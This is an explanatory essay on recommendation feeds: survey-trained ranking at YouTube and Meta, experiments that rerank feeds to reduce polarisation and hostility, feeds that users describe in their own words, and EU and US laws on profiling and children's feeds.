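One way to make these systems serve viewers better is to ask people whether they liked a particular video and use their answers in the ranking. Many platforms ask this question, though most don't ask people which tastes they would like to have. Researchers have also tested feeds that rank posts by something other than engagement, companies have given users more control, and lawmakers have begun to regulate feeds directly.

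### Predicting what viewers would say

A survey covers far too few videos to rank a feed by itself. Maya may see hundreds of clips in a week and answer a question about one. A platform therefore collects answers from many users and trains a model on them. For each answer, the model receives the information and predictions the system already had, such as how long the person would watch and whether they would like or skip the clip. The model learns which combinations go with good ratings and can then estimate how Maya would rate any clip, including those she is never asked about.

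In 2021 YouTube described its version, which asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. YouTube trains a model to predict these ratings and checks its predictions against answers kept out of the training data. Cristos Goodrow, who later testified for YouTube in Los Angeles, explained that he had sometimes stayed up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language.

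Suppose Maya would watch a prank clip for three minutes and have a 30% chance of rating it four or five stars. She would watch a cooking clip for two minutes and have a 70% chance of rating it that highly. A system that ranked by valued watchtime would put the cooking clip first, even though she would watch it for less time, because its expected valued watchtime is 1.4 minutes (2 × 0.7), compared with 0.9 minutes (3 × 0.3) for the prank clip. A YouTube help page now gives "long-term viewer satisfaction" as one of the algorithm's two goals, but the company does not publish how much weight it gives predicted ratings.

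Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a similar model for Facebook's short videos. Every day, the company asks viewers in randomly chosen sessions to rate, from one to five, how well a video matches their interests. It weights the answers to account for some kinds of people being more likely to ignore surveys, then converts each answer to a yes or a no. A small model uses the main ranking model's predictions to estimate the probability of a yes. The system then gives videos with a high probability a modest boost and moves those with a low probability down.

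Meta compared this model with its earlier rule for guessing people's interests. The table converts Meta's reported percentages into approximate counts per 1,000 rated videos.

| | Earlier rule | Model trained on surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Matched the viewer's interests, and the system predicted it | 178 | 260 |
| Matched, but the system missed it | 215 | 133 |
| Did not match, but the system predicted a match | 191 | 151 |
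| Did not match, and the system predicted it | 416 | 456 |

Judging by the percentages, only about 390 of every 1,000 videos matched people's interests. Guessing that no video matched would have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier rule (59.5%). The new model was right 71.5% of the time.

In Meta's live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ones fell by 6.8% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings are partly circular evidence, because Meta ranked videos by how it expected users to answer the survey and then used their answers to measure the result. The rise in engagement is also ambiguous, because people could regret some of the extra time, for example when a video that matches their interests perfectly keeps them up too late.

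Behavioural signals often contradict the surveys and each other. Meta has found, for example, that some Facebook users like a post and then ask to see less of the same. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026) describes a system, now running on a large short-video platform, that predicts a satisfaction score for each video and estimates how uncertain that score is. In tests, this brought the ranking closer to what viewers said in questionnaires.

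### What platform staff know about surveys

*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a one-day workshop with 18 participants, mostly from seven large platforms. Five of the seven were already using surveys about individual items. One platform said its predictions of people's survey answers typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the actual answers, so they accounted for only about 4% of the variation. Predictions that weak can improve millions of recommendations on average, but they reveal little about what one person thinks of a particular video.

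Survey wording also matters a great deal. On five-point scales, participants found it hard to get answers other than four or five, because "worth your time" is a low bar. YouTube once dealt with this by offering mostly flattering options, from "not good" through "very good" to "absolutely outstanding". Participants had also experimented with wording to find questions whose answers agreed with the company's existing measures of quality. A company can then use an innocuous question to justify demoting posts it already wanted to demote.

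Several platforms reported that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, though not every survey did. Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence of this link, but Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta have since published some. *Retentive Relevance* compared three questions about recommended videos, using almost 200,000 answers from 18 countries. A model based on people's behaviour predicted with 78% accuracy whether they would return the next day. Adding their answers about whether a video was worth their time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference, but adding how likely they said they were to return for more posts like it raised the accuracy to 83%.

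That last question is more useful to the company than to the viewer, because someone who scrolls out of habit and regrets it could truthfully answer "very likely". When the platform boosted videos predicted to get high answers and demoted those predicted to get low ones, visits per user rose by only 0.03% over 14 days. Taps on "not interested" fell by 2.6% and reports of bad content fell by 1.4%. These declines are better signs that viewers benefited.

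Companies usually decide whether to launch a change after testing it for one or two weeks, but some improvements take longer to show a benefit. Facebook removed several quality signals, such as those that demote clickbait, from the rankings of a random group of users. After a month, those users were slightly more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, a company that relied on the early results would have chosen the ranking that was worse even for its own business.

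Surveys about individual videos can miss effects that build up over months. If the feed has narrowed a viewer's tastes, that viewer may still rate every clip highly. No platform is known to check its rankings against the "safe shifts" discussed earlier. Broader surveys rarely detect any effect. Facebook's 2018 change, which gave more weight to comments and reshares, raised the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no effect on their general well-being. But such comparisons don't measure any effect on what creators post.

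Surveys are also less common than the workshop suggests. The Knight-Georgetown Institute describes their use in recommendation as "far from pervasive".

### Five rankings tested for six months

Outsiders can rearrange the posts a platform sends to someone's browser, even though they can't retrain its recommendation system. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings this way on Facebook, X and Reddit around the 2024 US presidential election. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and included 9,386 people.

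Participants installed a browser extension on their computers. When they opened one of the three sites, the extension intercepted the first few dozen posts and sent them to the researchers' server, which returned them in a new order, sometimes with posts added or removed. For a comparison group, the server returned the posts unchanged after the same delay.

Three of the rankings won a competition judged by experts, and the researchers chose the other two. The table shows each ranking's effect, in standard deviations, on affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

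| Ranking | What it did | Effect on polarisation |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults, moral outrage and similar content | −0.042 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans | Not significant |
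| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | Not significant |
| Add News | Inserted stories from 95 credible news sources, matched to the person's interests | −0.044 |

Across all five rankings, polarisation fell by 0.027 standard deviations, enough to move someone in the middle of the range past about 1% of other people. The gap between how warmly people felt towards the two parties shrank by 1.5 points on a 100-point scale, as people became warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. This gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades, so the rankings reversed roughly two and a half years of growth.

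The evidence for this effect is moderate. The researchers planned to examine ten main outcomes, and ten independent tests at the usual significance level would have a 40% chance of producing at least one false positive if there were no real effects. But all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and earlier experiments found effects of similar size.

People spent about 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. The increase on X is surprising if X's own ranking maximises viewing time, since almost any change to such a ranking should reduce it. Four of the five rankings seemed to increase time on X, while Diverse Approval reduced it. So at least on X, a feed can be less hostile without reducing viewing time.

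The rankings did not change people's well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other party or support for political violence. People reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations. The researchers asked whether they had felt a meaningful connection with others, learned something useful, seen something that affected them badly or seen content they considered bad for the world.

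Two rankings account for most of that decline. Reported experience fell by 0.068 standard deviations with Add News and by 0.064 with Challenging Stereotypes, but did not fall significantly with the ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted toxic ones. Stray and colleagues don't know why, but they suggest that bad news can upset people, that posts contradicting someone's beliefs can be unpleasant, and that the new posts may have displaced ones people valued. Add News illustrates the problem of paternalism from the previous section, because it reduced hostility between the parties but made people like their feeds less.

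The experiment changed feeds only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on phones, and only 3,739 people completed the final survey. It also could not show how creators would respond if a platform adopted one of these rankings for everyone. Stray and colleagues expect that creators would post more constructive material, which would increase the effect.

The results are also less informative about entertainment. The rankings were based on the text of posts, so photos and videos without captions kept their original positions. Someone who mainly watched uncaptioned comedy clips on Facebook would have seen much the same clips as before.

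### Feeds with less hostility

Demoting hostile posts can also change feelings quickly. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment on X that used a browser extension to rerank American users' feeds for a week, after three days of ordinary use. A language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party and support for political violence. Posts expressing at least four of these attitudes made up about a tenth of what people saw.

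In one experiment, the extension moved these posts far down the feed, which cut the number people saw by 91%. In the other, it added more of them near the top. The two experiments were completed by 1,256 people. Those who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder. The estimates are uncertain, and the true gain in warmth could plausibly be anything from 0.2 to 4.1 degrees.

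Participants also answered questions inside the feed, and seeing fewer hostile posts reduced the anger they reported by about five points out of 100 and their sadness by nearly four. The researchers found no difference in emotions after the experiment ended. This fits the idea that a feed can make people angry while they use it without changing how they feel the rest of the time.

Neither experiment significantly changed how long people spent on X, or how often they posted, liked or reshared. With so few participants, though, the researchers could easily have missed a change of 1%, which a company would consider large. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience. Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, told Northeastern University that they took care not to remove any posts because of concerns about censorship. But a post hundreds of places down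 a feed is nearly as hard to find as a removed one.

Another approach is to limit the influence of a few extreme users. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* describes a test on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build their own feeds. Researchers led by William Brady, who also led the earlier study of outrage on Twitter, assigned 2,000 Americans to one of three feeds for the eight weeks around the 2024 election. One ranked posts by predicted engagement, and another showed them in chronological order. The third demoted posts from people who post unusually often, and made toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely.

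Compared with the chronological feed, the engagement-based feed increased moral outrage and political content by roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. It also made people think others in their network were more hostile to the opposing party. It did not significantly change what participants posted, liked or shared.

The feed that limited extreme users contained less toxic content and outrage than the engagement-based one. After the election, its users also reported enjoying Bluesky more. This is unusually direct evidence that viewers benefited, because the researchers asked about enjoyment instead of inferring it from use. But Bluesky's users lean left, and the researchers built the engagement-based feed to resemble those of X and Meta. X and Meta have far more data on each user, so their real feeds may be better at finding posts people enjoy.

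Showing people less of what they dislike may be easier than adding what researchers think will do them good, which could explain why the effects on users' experience differ across these studies. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the two rankings that people liked less both added unfamiliar political or news posts to the feed. Demoting hostile posts did not clearly worsen users' experience there, and the similar change on Bluesky seems to have made the feed more enjoyable.

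### Letting people describe what they want

A researcher's ranking still reflects the researcher's idea of a good feed. Users could instead choose for themselves, and language models make this easier by letting people describe the feed they want in ordinary words.

*Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) tested such a system on Bluesky. A user writes a description such as "I want to see all posts related to US college basketball". A language model suggests sources of posts and writes rules for what to include and exclude. The system collects posts from those sources, and the model scores each one against the rules. The user decides how much relevance, recency and popularity affect the ranking, and can edit every step.

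Fifteen people used the system over several weeks and created 36 feeds. In 15 of those feeds, they asked for less of something, such as politics, outrage or news about the United States. One participant liked being able to see researchers' posts about their research without their posts about politics, which the participant had failed to achieve by muting 30 keywords.

Several participants were relieved that the feed no longer learned from their behaviour. One said a like or a reply could now mean something other than "I want to see this more". This addresses the problem with angry replies on X. But another already felt in control of an ordinary Twitter feed because they were careful about what they clicked.

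Writing instructions took more work than people were used to. Four participants put in significant effort and thought it was worth it. Five made few changes after their first attempt, because the feed was good enough. The other six were disappointed by their first feeds and either gave up or tried a different idea.

Participants also found some wishes hard to put into words. One tried to describe a feed that suited their sense of humour and found it "pretty hard to do". This is a serious limitation for entertainment, because people often recognise what makes them laugh but can't explain it. Another participant wanted to see less of a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Some participants wanted to combine both approaches, for example by showing the system posts they liked.

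Fifteen volunteers can show what such a system is like to use, but not how many people would bother with it. They had agreed to spend weeks building feeds, so they were probably keener than most users.

Instagram offers a simpler control to a much larger audience. Its Your Algorithm feature shows people a list of topics the system has inferred they like and lets them change it. Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram extends Your Algorithm to the main feed*, reports that Instagram first tested it on short videos in October 2025, extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and announced its extension to the main feed that June. The feature resembles Ashton and Franklin's suggestion that a system should show users the preferences it has inferred. But topics describe taste crudely, so someone who removes "comedy" to get rid of prank videos may lose stand-up as well.

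YouTube says that if viewers turn off their watch history and have little earlier history, their homepage shows a search bar and a menu but no recommended videos.

Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of their users touched controls like these, apart from following accounts. One platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control more prominent. Defaults matter even more. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only 0.72% of people hid like counts when they had to turn the setting on, but 35% left them hidden when that was the default.

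Even rarely used controls can improve everyone's feed, because a platform can train a model on the responses, as it does with survey answers. Facebook users give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones. Yet when the company used the negative reactions to predict which posts people would dislike, more users said that posts were worth their time, and "viral inflammatory content" fell by 8–10%. The people who use such controls are not a random sample, though, and some report or block posts to hide them from others.

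### What the law requires

Article 38 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (2022) requires the largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer at least one version without profiling for each of their recommendation systems. Profiling means the automated use of personal data to assess or predict things such as someone's interests or behaviour. The version without profiling could list videos chronologically or show everyone the most popular ones, and the personalised feed can remain the default. Article 27 requires platforms to explain the main factors in their rankings and to make it easy to switch between any options they offer.

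The act also requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create, including risks to mental well-being. The European Commission has applied this duty to addictive design. In February 2026, it preliminarily found that TikTok had broken the law through features such as infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations. This finding does not itself oblige TikTok to change anything, and the company can respond before the Commission decides. But the case goes further than Article 38 because it concerns the default feed.

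In March 2026, a jury in the United States awarded one woman damages against Meta and Google. The verdict did not specify how either company should rank videos, but the prospect of many similar awards could give companies a reason to change their designs.

Some states regulate children's feeds. New York's Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation (SAFE) for Kids Act and California's Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act, both from 2024, require a parent's consent before a company can show a minor a feed that selects posts using data about the child or the child's device. Without consent, the company can still show posts from accounts the child follows. New York's restrictions take effect 180 days after the state's attorney general issues final rules. NetChoice, a trade group for technology companies, has challenged California's law as a violation of free speech.

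In September 2026, Australia was still consulting on its draft Digital Duty of Care bill, which Constantin reports would make platforms prompt users to turn ranking off. A prompt is stronger than a setting people have to find, but weaker than a change to the default. The figures on hidden like counts suggest that the choice between these approaches could determine how many people are affected. Twitter long offered a chronological feed as an option, and between 1% and 10% of its users had opted out of the algorithm in 2022.

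No published study appears to have measured whether any of these laws has made viewers better off. The closest evidence comes from the 2020 experiment on Facebook and Instagram, in which a chronological feed reduced time spent by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram. It also increased the share of posts from untrustworthy sources, by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the platforms' usual rankings demote such posts as well as predict engagement. A law that removes the whole ranking can therefore remove protections along with the incentives it was meant to remove.

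The timing of a law may matter too. An adult who accepts Australia's prompt after ten years on Instagram might still follow many accounts the algorithm led them to, as people in the experiment on X probably did. The New York and California laws apply to some people before an algorithm has helped choose whom they follow, so they could have a larger effect. But the X experiment measured adults' politics, so it is weak evidence about what children will watch or enjoy.

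For someone who mainly watches videos from strangers, an unpersonalised feed may be a poor substitute. Maya could avoid the prank clips by turning profiling off, but she would also lose the cooking clips she was glad to find. Opt-out laws let her choose between the company's ranking and one that ignores her tastes. They don't require platforms to offer a feed ranked by how she would rate each video after watching it, although YouTube and Meta already predict such ratings.
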